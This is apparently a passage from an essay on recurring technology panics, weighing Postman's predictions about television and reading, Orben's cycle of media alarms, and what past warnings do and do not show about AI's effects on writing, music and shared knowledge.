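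### Television and the decline in reading

Neil Postman, an American media scholar, argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that television was turning politics, news, religion and education into entertainment. He thought Aldous Huxley had foreseen the danger better than George Orwell, and that nobody would need to ban books because nobody would want to read one. This prediction matters more here than the others because it concerns people losing the desire to keep up a practice.

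Evidence from politics partly supports his prediction. Daniel Hallin found that the average clip of a presidential candidate speaking on American network news shrank from 43 seconds in 1968 to 9 seconds in 1988. But millions of people now also listen to candidates talk for up to three hours on podcasts.

The best evidence on reading comes from Bone, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years*, who used diaries in which 236,270 Americans accounted for a single day. They also reviewed earlier surveys, which appear to conflict:

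| Source | What it counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-use diaries | Read for pleasure that day | 28% (2004) | 16% (2023) |
| National arts survey | Adults who read a book for pleasure in the past year | 61% (1992) | 49% (2022) |
| Survey of 17- and 18-year-olds | Read a book or magazine every day | 60% (late 1970s) | 16% (2016) |
| Pew telephone polls | Adults who read any book in the past year | about 75% (2011) | about 75% (2021) |

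Some of the conflict may come from the questions asked. A person who used to read every evening and now finishes one novel on holiday still counts as a reader in a yearly survey. The diaries also show that those who read spend longer on it, 97 minutes a day in 2023 compared with 83 in 2003. Reading seems to be changing from a common habit to a hobby that a minority pursues keenly.

The diaries may exaggerate the decline, because they probably leave out blogs and news that people read on their phones. Canadian surveys that included online reading show a different pattern. *Sedentary behaviour surveillance in Canada* reports that between 1986 and 2015, reading time fell by about 18 minutes a day among people aged 50 to 64 and by 12 minutes among those over 65, but hardly changed among younger adults.

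In the United States, too, the decline in reading for pleasure was steepest among people over 65, who still read the most. People who were 70 in 2023 had probably grown up with television, unlike those who were 70 in 2004. That fits Postman's theory, though smartphones spread over the same years and may also explain the decline. Bone and colleagues also cite evidence that reading for pleasure was already declining in the 1940s, when few homes had a television.

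The average reading score of American 17-year-olds in a long-running national test barely changed between 1984 and 2012, which Postman would not have expected. Scores have fallen since. In 2024, 32 percent of students in their last year of high school were below the basic level in the main national assessment, the highest share on record. In an international survey, American adults' literacy scores fell by 12 points between 2017 and 2023, and the share at the lowest levels rose from 19 to 28 percent. The pandemic and changes in the population explain some of this decline, and most of it came too early for chatbots to have caused it.

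Postman was right that people would read less, but his prediction that they would become worse at reading seems to have been wrong for about thirty years. Enough keen readers remain to teach others, though the number of people who want to learn may keep falling.

### Why technology panics recur

Orben describes a cycle she names after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push the same boulder uphill forever. A new technology becomes popular with children, and adults assume it affects them all in much the same way. Politicians win attention by opposing it and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory left over from the last technology, so they start again with the same questions about addiction and violence. Before they can settle anything, a newer technology arrives and everyone moves on.

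The paediatrician Mary Preston concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency, and his work helped bring in restrictions on them. Teenage aggression continued, and critics later blamed it on television and then on video games.

Some writers use this history to dismiss worries about AI. *Dream machine* (2026) calls the current alarm "merely the latest iteration" of a predictable cycle and compares it to the British Musicians' Union's motions against synthesisers. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) more cautiously suggests that some concerns may fade, as concerns about early portable cameras did.

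In Orben's account, a panic can end because a new technology has distracted everyone, in which case its ending is no evidence that the old technology was harmless. She also draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are clear, society has adapted to it so thoroughly that changing it is slow and expensive. She therefore wants governments to act earlier, on incomplete evidence, and keep correcting their policies.

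### How far past alarms are a guide to AI

People remember failed warnings because they are funny. They still laugh at Sousa's fear that the "national throat" would weaken, but his forecast about village bands, which came true by the 1920s, is less memorable. Lists of famous warnings therefore likely overrepresent failures. Ridicule can also hide the better arguments of the time. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) gives the example of the panic over teenagers' "sexting", which drew attention away from more serious questions of privacy and consent.

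The people who judge old warnings about a technology have grown up with it. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience of a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. That experience may correct a mistaken fear, or the technology may have changed people's values so that they approve of its effects. The historian Lynn Hunt has argued that eighteenth-century novels taught readers to sympathise with strangers and so helped prepare the way for human rights. If she is right, people who now find past warnings about novels absurd are judging them by values that novels helped to spread.

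Some predictions fail because people act on them. Sousa warned in an article that composers would stop writing if they earned nothing from recordings of their work. *John Philip Sousa and ‘The Menace of Mechanical Music’* places the article in a campaign to revise copyright law, and in 1909 Congress gave composers two cents for each roll or record. Nobody can know how many would have stopped without that money, so the fact that composers kept writing is not good evidence that his worry was unfounded.

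The six remaining cases are a small and biased sample. In none of them did a whole practice disappear beyond recovery, though particular songs and local traditions did. Even a random sample of six would be too small to rule out frequent, irreversible losses of whole practices. If 39 percent of new media caused such a loss, there would still be a 5 percent chance of finding none in six cases.

The alarm about AI is also weak evidence of serious harm. If people raised the alarm over every harmful medium and 90 percent of harmless ones, hearing it would justify raising an estimated 10 percent chance of serious harm to only 11 percent.

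The record of past predictions should make people more sceptical of sweeping claims, such as that AI will end human writing or music. It gives much less reason to doubt that AI will end or shrink particular practices, since writing, printing and recording each ended or shrank some. Whether those losses become permanent depends on the conditions for recovery in each case, and we can learn little about those conditions from past alarm over cultural decline.

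AI could also be an exception. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) raise objections to an economic model in which good AI advice makes shared knowledge collapse. One objection is the long record of similar alarms, but they still consider some erosion of shared knowledge a credible risk. They cite a study that found questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be asking chatbots instead, but other people can't learn from those private exchanges.

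Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, propose testing such comparisons by separating the consequences that follow from how a technology works from those that depend on people's choices. The printing press was bound to produce identical copies, but it helped split the Catholic Church only because translators and local princes took part. They count chatbots' blurring of sources among the unavoidable consequences, because a language model blends its sources before it answers, and adding citations only partly repairs this. A reader of Trithemius can identify him as the author and dispute his argument, which is harder with an answer that has no identifiable author. Qadri and colleagues think developers and regulators can still change how people use these systems, but only for a limited time.

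Earlier media still needed people to make the works they carried, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, and this may be the most important difference from AI. Professionals therefore kept practicing the skills even when amateurs gave them up, and beginners had a reason to learn. If AI can also supply the books and songs, and audiences accept them, beginners will have less reason to learn, and none of the six cases shows what would happen then.
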